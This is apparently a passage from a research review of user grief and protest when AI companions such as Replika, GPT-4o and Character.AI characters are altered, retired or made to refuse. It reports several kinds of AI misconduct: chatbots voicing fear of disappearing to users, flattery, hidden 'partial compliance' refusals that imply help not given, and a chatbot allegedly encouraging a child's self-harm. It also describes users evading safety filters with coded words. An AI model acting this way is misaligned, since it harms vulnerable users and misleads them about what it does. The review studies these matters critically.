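It is impossible to tell from forum posts alone which part of the update upset people, so De Freitas and colleagues ran experiments. They recruited people online and excluded those who did not use a companion app, leaving 320 for the first experiment. These participants were more ordinary users than those in the Reddit samples. Most saw their companion as a friend, and 77% had no subscription.

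Each participant imagined that the company had updated the app that day. Half imagined that the companion thought and acted as before, and the other half that it had lost interest in deep interactions, rejected their attempts to hang out and was cold towards them. Half of each group also read that they could return to the original companion. All participants then rated how much they would mourn the companion, how much value the app had lost, and whether the companion was still the same.

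The second experiment, with 302 users, tested whether an improvement could also hurt. One group imagined a companion with much better language skills. Another imagined one that could talk to thousands of people at once and was "deeply in love" with more than 600 of them, an idea from the film *Her*. A third group imagined no change. Participants agreed that both upgraded companions were technically more capable than the original.

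| Imagined update | Mourning (100-point scale) |
|---|---|
| **First experiment (320 users)** | |
| No change | 8 |
| No change, with the option to revert | 16 |
| Cold and rejecting | 51 |
| Cold and rejecting, with the option to revert | 39 |
| **Second experiment (302 users)** | |
| No change | 14 |
| Better language skills | 21 |
| In love with hundreds of other users | 40 |

Participants were randomly assigned an update to imagine, so the differences within each experiment are causal, unlike the forum results. An update that made the companion cold raised expected mourning by 42 points when it could not be reversed. An update that left the companion in love with hundreds of others raised it by 26 points, even though it removed no features. However, participants were predicting their feelings about an imaginary event and may have overestimated how badly they would take it.

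The option to revert reduced mourning by about 12 points among people who imagined a cold companion, but they still mourned more than people whose companion had not changed. In the unchanged group, the option slightly increased mourning, perhaps because it made people suspect a hidden difference.

The imagined offer also came at the same time as the update, whereas Luka's came after seven weeks of confusion. The experiment therefore supports keeping the old version available when a new one arrives, but it is much weaker evidence that restoring the old version later can repair the harm. De Freitas and colleagues still conclude that companies would do better to avoid such disruptive changes.

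### Does identity discontinuity explain the grief?

De Freitas and colleagues think that changes like these hurt because of identity discontinuity. In their account, an update makes people feel that the original companion has gone, and that feeling leads them to mourn. They tested this with mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. In the first experiment, identity discontinuity accounted for almost all of the effect of coldness on mourning.

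That is less conclusive than it sounds, because the experimenters randomly assigned the updates but not people's feelings about identity. They asked about identity and mourning on the same page, in random order, so someone upset by the scenario might have agreed more strongly with both sets of statements. The team had also expected that the option to revert would comfort people who already felt they had lost their companion. After seeing the data, they concluded instead that it made people less likely to feel that loss in the first place. This is plausible but needs a new test.

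The second experiment shows that identity discontinuity alone does not determine how much people mourn. Improving the companion's language skills raised the discontinuity score from 18 to 46 but raised mourning by less than 8 points. The companion's love for hundreds of others raised the discontinuity score only a little further, to 57, but raised mourning by 26 points. Users can apparently feel that a companion has changed a great deal without grieving much, if the change does not threaten the relationship. In the mediation estimates, the path through identity discontinuity predicts that better language skills would raise mourning by about 15 points, roughly twice the actual rise, so something about the improvement must have made up for part of the loss.

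People can also grieve for a companion they believe is still there. Andrew McCarroll, another of the users Tong interviewed, said of his Replika, "The person I knew is gone," as the theory predicts. Butterworth's remark that Lily Rose "knows" what has happened to her doesn't fit as easily, because it suggests he thought she was still the same Lily Rose, but impaired. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found this pattern in other companion forums, where users who blame the platform may see their companion as intact but trapped behind restrictions. The Replika users who swapped filter workarounds may have felt the same way. Their distress looks more like being kept from a partner than losing one to death.

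In a supplementary experiment, participants thought that removing erotic role play or making a companion cold disrupted its identity more than removing its facial expressions. This supports the theory that people identify a companion more by how it relates to them than by how it looks. It also suggests that losing erotic role play matters in itself, although participants were imagining its loss from an existing relationship.

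### The 2026 version and the comparison with ChatGPT

A later version of the research appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026. Its biggest change was the addition of a second event, OpenAI's release of GPT-5 to ChatGPT users in August 2025. Boles explains that the new model was reportedly colder and less flattering than its predecessor. Adding the ChatGPT forums increased the forum study from 12,793 posts to 54,861.

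Negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forums and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forums. Users of both products described a chatbot that was "gone" or had become "someone else". Sadness and anger about the loss also increased in both groups. The ChatGPT users had not lost erotic role play, so its removal cannot be necessary for this kind of reaction. A colder manner may be enough to cause it, as the experiment with imagined updates also suggests.

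The reaction was stronger on the Replika forums, where the negative share rose by 25 points, compared with 13 for ChatGPT. De Freitas's team considers this consistent with Replika's focus on intimacy. But OpenAI had advertised its release in advance, while Luka had given no warning, so surprise could explain some of the gap. Many people on a ChatGPT forum also presumably care about code or essays and would not notice a change in warmth. It is impossible to tell from only two events how much each of these differences contributed.

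The size of the Replika effect also differs between the two versions of the paper. Based on the preprint's daily counts, the share of negative posts rose by roughly 13 percentage points, from about 25% before the removal to about 38% afterwards. In the journal version, it rose by roughly 25 points, from 13% to about 38%. The exact size of the increase probably depends on which posts the team included and how it classified them.

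The mental health figures changed even more because the preprint and the journal version calculated them from different sets of posts. In the preprint, 0.65% of all posts after the removal mentioned mental health. The journal version looked only at posts that expressed attachment-related loss, and about 20% of those on the Replika forums also mentioned mental health, compared with 15% for ChatGPT. The journal figures describe people who were already grieving in public, so they do not show that a fifth of users were in crisis.

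The Replika data in both versions end before 24 March, when Luka brought the old companions back, so the forum studies cannot show whether the restoration helped. The best evidence on this is still the experiment with an imagined offer.

### Separating the boundary from the way it arrived

The preprint's posts came from 3,784 accounts, about 0.2% of the two million users Replika claimed at the time. The people who posted were an unusual group, and some had probably come to the forums only because they were upset. *Me and My Bot* (2026), a study of what people discuss in companion forums, found that less than 8% of posts about relationships were mainly about sex. Companionship and romance were each about six times as common. This suggests that the Replika episode is a poor guide to what companion users usually talk about. It doesn't show that few people wanted erotic role play, because some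 forums ban explicit material and a post about romance could also involve erotic role play.

Relieved users are also unlikely to turn up in forums full of grieving ones. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025) examines reviews by Replika users who had received unwanted sexual messages. One had downloaded the app to discuss his problems, and everything was fine until it suggested sending sexy pictures. A limit on sexual content might have increased his trust in Replika. De Freitas and colleagues set out to measure harm, and their method was poorly suited to detecting such a benefit.

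The removal combined several possible causes of distress for the users it hurt. They met a new limit and lost, without warning or explanation, something Luka had advertised and charged for. The refusals were curt and seemed to come from the companion. For weeks, users did not know whether the change was permanent, and a companion might refuse one day and agree the next. Any of these could have caused distress without the others. The refund posts suggest that losing something they had paid for mattered to users, and the experiment suggests that coldness did too. Comparing many similar cases might help to separate the causes, but Do and colleagues found no other removal of a specific feature among the 30 disruptions they studied.

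In their main experiment, De Freitas and colleagues tested coldness and rejection together and did not include a warm companion that kept a limit. A further experiment could vary refusal and coldness separately. One group would imagine a companion that refuses erotic role play but stays as affectionate as before. It might say, "Luka doesn't let me do sexual scenes any more. That isn't because of anything you did, and I still want to hear how the interview went." A second group would imagine a companion that turns cold but still agrees to erotic role play. A third would imagine both changes, and a fourth neither. If the first group mourned as much as the third, that would strongly support the view that boundaries feel like rejection. If it mourned little more than the fourth, coldness would seem to cause most of the harm.

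Luka also unintentionally made another rough comparison possible when it restored erotic role play only for people who had joined before 1 February 2023. Newer users had the limit from the start, while older users had seen it imposed suddenly. De Freitas and colleagues did not compare the two groups. Such a comparison would be biased, since people who wanted erotic role play could have chosen another app once they knew that Replika no longer offered it to newcomers. But if many of the newer users who stayed grew as close to their companions as the older users had, it would be hard to argue that a limit on sex prevents attachment.

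## ChatGPT's model replacements and Character.AI's ban on minors

Luka removed erotic role play from Replika but kept its companions available. Two other companies later cut users off more completely. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, the model behind many people's ChatGPT companions, in August 2025, restored it within days, and retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. Between those two withdrawals, Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. Neither company was mainly removing erotic role play, and both Character.AI's ban and GPT-4o's final retirement came with weeks of notice, so these cases help narrow down what hurt Replika's users.

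### The loss, return and retirement of GPT-4o

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, longer than any other since the original, according to Wu's *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*. In April 2025, well before withdrawing the model, OpenAI rolled back an update that had made it too flattering and agreeable.

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5, made it the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. It had promoted GPT-5 in advance but gave little warning that GPT-4o would disappear. During the launch demonstration, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. Thousands of users protested within hours, and one student told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option for paying users.

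They did not get quite the same service back. In September, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch models partway through a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. Someone might tell GPT-4o about her father's death and get the next reply from GPT-5. This switching was closer to a boundary than the August replacement because it was a standing rule about certain subjects.

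OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and did so on 13 February. *Chatbot lovers foreshadow AI's new normal* (Jones, 2026) cites a newspaper report that OpenAI made the decision partly because the model's potential harms were hard to reduce. OpenAI said it had built GPT-4o's warmth into its newer models, but people with AI companions told Jones that these models communicated differently and that some users were mourning.

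Another of Jones's interviews suggests that OpenAI had reason to worry about dependence. Abbey, a 45-year-old single mother who considered herself married to a ChatGPT companion called Lucian, was working with a therapist to cut her time with Lucian from 15 hours a day to eight. She also said that talking to Lucian had helped her recover from an abusive relationship.

After the retirement, developers could still use a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, but OpenAI did not preserve the later version that ChatGPT users had known. A determined user could therefore still reach a model closely related to the one behind her old companion.

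### What the protesters said they had lost

Protesters used the hashtag #keep4o. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai collected 1,482 English posts with the hashtag, posted on X between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers read every post and coded what it said about GPT-4o. About 27% of posts expressed attachment to the model, and 13% described relying on it for work.

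Of the 192 posts about work, 93 also expressed attachment, and one creative professional called the model "my partner in my creative business". Another 309 posts expressed attachment without mentioning work, about three times the 99 that mentioned work without expressing attachment. Some users saw their companion as inseparable from the model, and one wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

Lai also used word lists to examine how users protested. Posts that mentioned losing a choice were nearly twice as likely as others to mention rights, consent or having a say (28% against 15%), but not clearly more likely to express grief or betrayal. Among posts with words such as "forced" or "imposed", the share mentioning rights, consent or having a say rose to 52%, though there were only 31 of these posts. People seem to have had at least two separate complaints. Consulting users before a change might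 address the complaint about fairness, but it would do little for someone who missed Rui.

These percentages may be unreliable because the posts came from just 381 accounts, and people writing under a protest hashtag may exaggerate their grief or anger. Wu's corpus is much larger, with 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts. It runs from August 2025 to March 2026, so it also covers the final retirement. Wu used a language model to sort the posts by subject, reasons for keeping GPT-4o, and demands.

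The most common subject was OpenAI's handling of the dispute and whether users could trust the company. It accounted for 15% of the posts clear enough to classify, slightly more than people's experiences with GPT-4o. Among posts with a specific demand, users asked for an explanation or accountability from OpenAI in 46%, access to the model in 42%, and compensation or similar redress in about 1%.

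Yet among people who gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, the most common kind (37%) was trust, emotional support or the continuity of a relationship. The movement therefore combined trust in the companion with distrust of the company, although Wu did not check whether the same people felt both. It did not help that an OpenAI employee wrote of GPT-4o on X, "I hope it dies soon."

About a fifth of the posts with demands (21%) objected to changes in how the model behaved, including the switching of emotional conversations, safety mechanisms and other restrictions. This is the corpus's closest measure of opposition to boundaries, and it is half the share that demanded access. However, a hashtag about keeping a model naturally attracts people who want access to it. Wu's figures are also rough. Only the coding of reasons has had a reliability check so far, which used 200 posts and one human coder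 and found moderate to good agreement.

Reactions also differed by language. In *The GPT-4o Shock*, Naito (2025) compared 74 Japanese and 76 English posts from 8 and 9 August 2025 and found attachment in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. Part of the gap comes from English posts that Naito could not classify, many of them memes and in-jokes. Without the unclassifiable posts in both languages, the figures are 91% and 56%.

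Naito attributes the difference to culture, arguing that Japanese users tend to see themselves in terms of their relationships and so describe the loss of a partner, whereas English speakers turn more readily to protest or irony. He did not measure this, and people who post in the two languages may differ in other ways. He also put ambiguous posts in the more emotional category, which could have raised the Japanese figure because unclear tone was more common in Japanese posts. Even so, the comparison is a good reason not to assume that English-language forums represent everyone.

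### How people carried companions through the update

In *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT*, Lee and colleagues studied what people did when their companions changed. They interviewed 13 people, surveyed 43 and analysed 41,867 posts and comments from the Reddit forum MyBoyfriendIsAI. About a third of the forum's discussion was about model changes and ways of coping with them.

The forum's mood was slowly improving before GPT-5 arrived and slowly worsened afterwards, with little immediate drop. De Freitas and colleagues, by contrast, found a sharp rise in negative posts on ChatGPT forums. The results may differ because Lee's team drew heavily on the forum's highest-rated and newest posts, which may not cover August 2025 evenly.

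Many users tried to restore the old companion. They wrote instructions describing the companion's personality, kept long records of their shared history, and repeated "anchor" phrases that seemed to bring back its usual manner. One woman used the word "glow" instead of "love" to avoid setting off a safety response. Others copied their records to Claude, Grok, Gemini or another system. One participant who moved her companion to Grok found that he said the same things as before but was "maybe a little less poetic".

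The chatbots sometimes produced messages about being afraid of disappearing, which Lee and colleagues think probably spurred users to attempt these rescues. Such messages could make an ending harder to accept, even for a user who knows that a language model generated them.

The interviews also suggest that some attached users value resistance from their companion. They described being "called out" as a milestone in the relationship, and disagreements could make it seem more authentic. But they resented safety replies, which they compared to censorship or a lobotomy. This may be partly because they attributed disagreements to the companion and safety replies to OpenAI. The two also differed in tone and in what they prevented, so the interviews cannot show that users would welcome a limit that seemed to come from the companion.

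One survey respondent was pleased that GPT-5 made her companion "no longer mindlessly sycophantic". Lee and colleagues conclude that disruptions rarely ended these relationships, but they recruited mainly from communities of people with AI companions, so people who gave up on their companions in August and left the forums would have been unlikely to take part.

Efforts to restore a companion can also become hard to stop. Poonsiriwong and colleagues quote a user who kept loading old conversations and letters into a chatbot, knowing that "she will glitch, and die again", and who described this as an addiction. Most of Lee's interviewees were more positive about the time they spent maintaining their companions, so the same techniques could comfort some people and prolong the loss for others.

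### Did newer models lose their empathy?

Protesters often said that OpenAI's newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy. Michael and Anastasia Keeman tested this in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* by comparing GPT-4o with the reasoning model o4-mini and with GPT-5-mini, a smaller model in the GPT-5 family.

A clinical psychologist wrote the user's side of 14 conversations, eight about mental health and six about companionship. In one, a lonely retiree comes to depend on the chatbot, and in another, a user tries to start a romance with it. Every conversation had ten user messages, which stayed the same whatever the model replied. Each model went through each conversation five times, for a total of 2,100 replies.

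An automated judge scored every reply from 1 to 10 on six measures, four of which matter most here. Empathy meant recognising and validating the user's feelings. Boundary safety meant keeping the relationship between the user and the AI appropriate. Crisis detection meant noticing danger and responding suitably. Advice safety meant avoiding harmful advice and leaving clinical matters to clinicians.

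| Average score out of 10 | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini | Statistically significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 | No |
| Boundary safety | 9.91 | 9.83 | 9.89 | No |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 | Yes |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 | Yes |

The models differed much more in some conversations than they did on average. In a conversation with a 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm, GPT-4o's crisis detection score fell to 3.6 in its second and third replies, while GPT-5-mini's never dropped below 7.8. In a conversation about panic attacks, GPT-4o scored higher on advice safety, with 9.68 to GPT-5-mini's 7.64.

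The Keemans conclude that users mistook a change in caution for a loss of empathy, and they suggest two reasons. First, GPT-4o was less predictable, so it may occasionally have produced a strikingly sensitive reply that people remembered. Second, it reliably referred people with medical questions to a doctor, which may have felt like care. If the second reason is right, a firm limit can make a chatbot seem warmer.

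The Keemans did not test either explanation, and the first fits their data poorly. Empathy scores varied more for o4-mini than for GPT-4o, yet o4-mini did not inspire similar devotion. They argue that few ordinary users ever chatted with o4-mini. That is plausible, but it does not show that variation explains GPT-4o's appeal.

The main result is also less certain than the paper's title implies. The lack of a significant difference does not prove that the models are equally empathetic, especially when the scores are so close to the maximum that there was almost no room for one model to do better than another. All three averaged above 9.8 for boundary safety. The judge was a language model, and the Keemans had no human ratings to check it against. The paper discloses that the judge was also part of EmpathyC, a product of the company Michael Keeman founded.

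The test also did not reproduce what the protesters had experienced. It used GPT-5-mini instead of GPT-5, the model that had replaced GPT-4o in August. The Keemans ran it through OpenAI's service for developers, which lacked ChatGPT's memory and did not switch emotional conversations to another model. They also instructed every model to be warm, which may have reduced the difference users had noticed.

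A model could score perfectly on empathy and still lack what people valued in GPT-4o. Some of Lee and colleagues' interviewees missed its humour and spontaneity. A chatbot can acknowledge that a user is sad without sounding like the companion who used to tease her about her cooking. The empathy study is reasonable evidence that a small newer model can recognise and validate feelings about as well as GPT-4o, but weak evidence that users imagined the change.

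### Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors

Character.AI restricted who could use its companions, rather than how they behaved. On 29 October 2025, the company announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). They could still make videos, stories and streams with the characters. The company also introduced a new age-checking system.

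Several families had sued Character.AI by then. One lawsuit concerned Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who died by suicide minutes after interacting with one of its chatbots. In another, two Texas families alleged psychological abuse of children aged 11 and 17. They said a chatbot had encouraged one of the children to harm himself and suggested that killing his parents could be a reasonable response to limits on his screen time. The US Federal Trade Commission was also examining how chatbots from seven companies, including Character.AI, affected children.

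Some people who supported the ban feared its immediate effects. KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* reports that Setzer became despondent after his mother took away his phone as a punishment. She later interpreted this as both withdrawal and grief. A single case cannot show that losing the chatbot led to his death, particularly since he had used it intensively for months. But Jodi Halpern, a bioethics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, said children might feel as if their best friend had just died, and she thought the risk serious enough to ask the state's health department to warn parents.

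Character.AI did more to prepare users than Luka had. It limited minors to two hours of chat a day and planned to lower the limit over the following weeks. It announced the ban in the app and on forums, and gave teenagers lists of other online communities and mental health resources. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children's use of technology, still wanted a slower reduction and more help reaching clinicians. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families, objected that the company had not addressed the effect of suddenly cutting off children who had become dependent. She also pointed out that adults still had the features that encouraged dependence.

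There is little evidence on how teenagers reacted. Some users called the ban "absolute hell", and Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, found posts that described age restrictions as the loss of a way to cope and asked for time to adjust. The 3,930 Reddit posts they studied came from a wide range of forums, and they used software to guess from the text whether the writer was a teenager. They did not measure teenagers' wellbeing before and after the ban.

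There seems to be no published follow-up of the teenagers who lost access, so it is unknown how long any distress lasted, whether they later slept better and saw more of their friends, or how many moved to other apps. Some may never have left Character.AI. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people's use of the platform, describes its age limits as easy to get around with a false birth date and mentions anecdotal signs that minors still had access.

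Adult users may now lose their companions too. In October 2026, Character.AI's owner filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which usually lets a US company keep operating while it reorganises its debts. KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* reports that the filing raised questions about what will happen to millions of users' private conversations. *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) says the bankruptcy would not have surprised people who had followed the company. It is unclear whether the loss of younger users contributed to the bankruptcy.

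### How the changes compare

The table compares the three later changes with Replika's. The percentages for Replika and for GPT-4o's first removal come from De Freitas and colleagues' 2026 study, and the evidence on GPT-4o's retirement comes from Wu.

| Change | Notice | Users | What they lost | Could they get it back? | Measured reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika, February 2023 | None | All users | Erotic role play, often along with a warm manner | After seven weeks, if they had joined before 1 February | Negative forum posts rose from 13% to 38% |
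| GPT-4o, August 2025 | Little | Most ChatGPT users | A familiar model | Within days, if they paid | Negative forum posts rose from 20% to 33% |
| Character.AI, November 2025 | 27 days, with daily limits | Under-18s | Open-ended chat | Not until they turned 18 | None, though individual posts describe distress |
| GPT-4o, February 2026 | About two weeks | ChatGPT users who still chose GPT-4o | A familiar model | No | #keep4o posts reached their highest level |

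The reaction to GPT-5 suggested that people can grieve for a companion even when it has no new limits. Comparing ChatGPT's model replacements with Character.AI's ban cannot show how much a boundary would hurt by itself, because no company introduced a limit while changing nothing else, including the companion's manner.

GPT-4o's two removals are the closest thing to a test of whether advance notice helps, since the company and the model were the same. Users got about two weeks' warning the second time, yet they posted more than ever. They might have been even more upset without the warning, since other things had also changed. The second removal was final, and by then users had been organising their protest for six months. The remaining users had also deliberately chosen GPT-4o over its successors, so they were probably more attached to it than the average ChatGPT user had been in August.

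The evidence also doesn't support ranking the four events by how much harm they did. A rise in the share of negative posts can't be compared with the number of posts under a hashtag, and Character.AI's ban has no comparable figure. The ban affected children, who may react differently from adults and have less freedom to find a replacement.

All four changes also disrupted existing relationships. Teenagers who tried to join Character.AI after the ban could be a comparison group, like Replika's newer users, but researchers would have to look for them outside the forums where users mourn.

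### Managing the end of a companion

Almost everyone who has studied these events wants companies to warn users before changing or withdrawing a companion. The best evidence for this is the experiment mentioned earlier, in which a warning reduced feelings of loss when an interaction with an AI ended, though losing a companion of two years is a much bigger event. Warnings may also make some of the distress start earlier, since #keep4o posts rose rapidly as soon as OpenAI announced the February retirement.

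A second proposal is to phase out the old companion gradually. Naito recommends a short period in which users can choose between the old and new models. In the experiments with imagined updates, being able to undo the update reduced mourning for a companion that had turned cold. After OpenAI brought back GPT-4o, paying users had about six more months with it. Some may have used the time to adjust, and others may have grown more attached or begun to hope that OpenAI would give in again. The studies of the protest cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

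Keeping an old model also has risks. In the Keemans' test, GPT-4o was worse than GPT-5-mini at noticing a crisis, so a user who stayed with it for comfort might be less likely to get help when she was in danger. Naito also worries that companies will be slower to fix unsafe models because they fear a backlash from attached users. These are good reasons to set a fixed end date for old models, and to introduce important safety limits before millions of people grow attached to a model without them.

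Chat export would let users keep their conversations or take them to another service. Lai also suggests carrying parts of the relationship over to a new model. The people Lee and colleagues interviewed had already tried to do this themselves, with mixed success. An archive could comfort someone who wants a keepsake, but the user who kept reloading her old letters had an archive too. Companies would do well to say plainly whether the old companion can come back, since an export might do less harm if users did not mistake it for a way to restore the companion.

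Poonsiriwong and colleagues want companies to plan how a companion will end as part of the product. One of their designs is a cloud-shaped companion with a limited lifespan, which the user knows about from the start. Another clearly marks role play as fiction and treats it as practice for real conversations. When the companion's life ends, the user is supposed to have gained skills she can use with other people. The cloud's lifespan is an unusually clear boundary, and it might prevent some of the shock of an unexpected loss, but it might also put off the people who most want a lasting companion.

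These designs have not been tested with users, according to *What Happens When an AI Companion "Dies"?*, a summary on OpenAI's community forum. It also lists the team's other suggestions, such as a gradual "sunset mode" and a review of the psychological impact before major updates. The team was also concerned that steering people towards human company can be paternalistic, particularly if they have no welcoming community to turn to. Some forum members rejected the whole idea. One argued that companies should teach users not to see a person in the software, rather than arrange a humane ending for a chat.

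The Keemans propose that, before replacing a model, companies compare how the old and new versions handle emotional conversations, including at the moments of greatest risk. Wu would add users' own accounts of what they value. Both would be useful, because a company that measured only empathy and safety could miss the loss of humour that upset people.

Companies could test several of these ideas the next time they retire a model. They could randomly give some users two weeks' notice and others three months, and offer a chat export to half of each group. Several months later, they would need to ask all of these users how they were doing, including those who had cancelled their subscriptions.

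## How people react to refusals and reminders

In an experiment, unlike in the changes at Luka, OpenAI and Character.AI, researchers can give people the same request and vary only the reply. These experiments show that the wording of a refusal strongly affects how people react to it, at least in the first few minutes. There is much less evidence about reminders that a companion is not human, although some American states already require them.

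### How a chatbot words its refusal

*As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester et al., 2024) compared four styles of refusal: brief with no reason given, factual, opinionated, and diverting the user to something else. One of its two studies covered requests a chatbot could not technically fulfil, and the other covered requests its rules did not allow. People found the brief refusal the most frustrating and the least useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally liked the diverting style.

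Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, also tested partial compliance, a refusal that isn't stated as one. They had 480 people in the United States rate replies to eight requests each, giving 3,840 ratings. Every request sounded innocent, but the researchers told participants to imagine a motive for making it. Someone asking for classic jokes, for example, might be a humorist compiling a coffee-table book, or might want to use the jokes against a particular group. Each participant saw four full answers and four refusals, one of each type. GPT-4o had written all the replies in advance.

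People liked full answers best, even when they were playing someone with a harmful motive. Partial compliance was the best-received kind of refusal, lowering ratings of helpfulness, satisfaction, transparency and willingness to use the chatbot again by less than half as much as a flat refusal did. Refusals that gave a reason or offered something else fell in between. Those that gave a reason did slightly better of the two, especially on transparency.

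The imagined motive had almost no effect on the ratings by itself. The ratings depended most on whether the reply matched what the participant had expected. Participants playing a harmful role gave a chatbot better reason to refuse, yet they reacted worse to refusals than participants with innocent motives did. The ratings therefore measure how easily people accept a refusal and are a poor guide to whether the chatbot should have refused.

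### Five replies to one request

Suppose a woman has talked to the same companion every night for a year. After reading that another company is shutting down its chatbots, she writes, "Promise me you'll always be here." Her companion's maker cannot be sure of keeping that promise. The replies below are invented examples of the five types that Zheng and colleagues compared.

| Reply type | What it does | Illustration |
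|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | Declines without a reason | "I can't promise that." |
| Explanation | Declines and gives the reason | "I can't promise that, because the company that runs me could change me or shut me down." |
| Redirection | Declines and offers something related | "I can't promise that, but we could make a list of people you can call on a bad night." |
| Partial compliance | Sounds cooperative, stays general and never says that it is declining | "It matters so much to have someone who stays. You can talk to me at any hour, and lots of people find that a comfort." |
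| Full compliance | Does what she asked | "I promise. I'll always be here." |

Everything in the partly compliant reply could be true, yet she might easily think she had been promised what she wanted. If the company retires the companion in the spring, she may feel that it deceived her. The explanation would probably disappoint her more tonight, but it would give her months to prepare. A survey of her satisfaction right after the reply would miss this difference.

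The requests in the experiment concerned offensive language, dangerous or sensitive topics, false information and privacy, and most were less personal than hers. A vague reply to her request withholds the truth about the relationship rather than a risky detail.

### The honesty of partial compliance

Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that partial compliance creates an "illusion of compliance", but point out that people also give vague, cooperative-sounding answers to be polite when a plain "no" would strain a relationship. That is a reasonable defence for small matters. However, someone who gets an evasive answer from a friend can often read the friend's face or ask a third person, while the user of an AI companion has only the text, which reads like an ordinary answer.

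Participants rated partial compliance as more transparent than a flat refusal. This is understandable, since a flat refusal gives no reasons. But participants saw each reply only once and had little chance to discover what a partial answer had left out, so their ratings are weak evidence that partial compliance was honest.

A hidden refusal can also mislead someone about the facts. If a man asks his companion whether he can drink while taking a new antidepressant, it might reply only with general remarks about alcohol and mood. He could take its silence about his medicine to mean there is no particular risk. If it told him it would not advise on that medicine, he would know to ask a pharmacist.

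The best evidence about what happens over time comes from an interview in *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) with a woman who used ChatGPT for support after a parent's death. She said soft refusals, which steer the conversation elsewhere, may feel gentler to newcomers. But she called them "camouflaged" for regular users and said they polluted the voice that was supposed to support her. She had come to prefer hard refusals because she could at least tell when she had set off a safety rule. She is only one person, and not all the replies she described were partial compliance in the strict sense, but she was complaining about the same concealment.

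It is also unclear why partial compliance did so well in the experiment. Unlike redirection, it hid the refusal and gave people some information immediately instead of only offering to. Zheng and colleagues did not test a reply that gives the same general information but openly says what it leaves out. For the man with the antidepressant, that reply might include, "I can tell you how alcohol affects mood, but I won't advise on your medicine, so please ask a pharmacist about that." It would be more honest than partial compliance, and might be almost as popular if people mainly valued getting something useful.

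How often users encounter hidden refusals seems to depend on the request. The nine models that Zheng and colleagues tested used partial compliance less than other kinds of refusal, and the reward models that help train such systems often scored it poorly. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that newer models such as GPT-5, when asked to repeat Wikipedia text, increasingly implied that they were complying without doing what the user asked. But in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models and found that the refusals were mostly explicit. Only 4% of the replies delivered part of what was requested.

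Partial compliance looks like a poor default for a companion. The experiment measured its benefits within minutes, but a long-term user would likely learn to doubt whether a friendly answer is complete. No study seems to have followed users long enough to measure this effect.

### Repeated refusals and explanations

Users of AI companions may get many refusals, so the effect of a single one could be misleading. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 American adults a chatbot's replies to 18 general questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. The chatbot refused none, two or four of the questions, depending on the group. Some groups also got a reason, either that the chatbot could not find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information. Half of the remaining answers were true, and the researchers had deliberately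 made the other half false.

Explaining refusals helped only when they were rare. With two refusals, giving a reason raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. With four, it raised satisfaction only from 1.24 to 1.41, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals of any kind, even though they rated the false answers less accurate than the true ones.

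Nahar and colleagues found no sign that saying "I don't know" made people trust a chatbot's other answers more. People rated those answers as about equally accurate whether the chatbot refused none, two or four of the questions.

The refusals also did little to spoil the rest of the experience. The average satisfaction was 3.38 in the group that saw no refusals and 3.21 in the group that saw two with explanations. If the refusals had affected nothing else, 16 answers rated 3.38 and two refusals rated 1.91 would give an average of:

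(16 × 3.38 + 2 × 1.91) ÷ 18 ≈ 3.22

In the study, people disliked the two refusals but seem to have enjoyed the other answers just as much. Their overall opinion of the chatbot, which combined warmth, competence, trust, usefulness and willingness to use it again, did not clearly differ between the groups either.

People with a strong need for definite answers were an exception, rating the chatbot that never refused 0.41 points higher than the ones that did. They were also worse at telling true answers from false ones. The people who most want a chatbot to always answer may therefore be among those most misled by its wrong answers.

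In these refusals, the chatbot admitted ignorance ("I couldn't find sufficient relevant information") rather than rejecting the user or the relationship. Participants also could not predict which questions it would refuse, whereas users can learn a standing boundary. The result is therefore a better warning about erratic filters, like Replika's, than about consistent limits.

### Refusals in conversations about mental health

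The participants in these experiments had no existing bond with the chatbot. They made factual or risky requests and mostly reported how satisfied they were. Trust within a bond would show up in other ways, such as whether people return after a refusal, confide as much as before and still rely on what the companion tells them. Interviews with people who use chatbots for support come closer to examining this kind of trust, but the samples are small and there is no comparison group.

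Tang and colleagues surveyed 32 chatbot users, 17 of whom used chatbots for companionship, and 21 mental health professionals. Thirteen of the users had experienced a refusal while seeking support. The team then interviewed six users and ten professionals, who described a refusal as part of a longer experience that included what users had expected of the chatbot and what they did afterwards.

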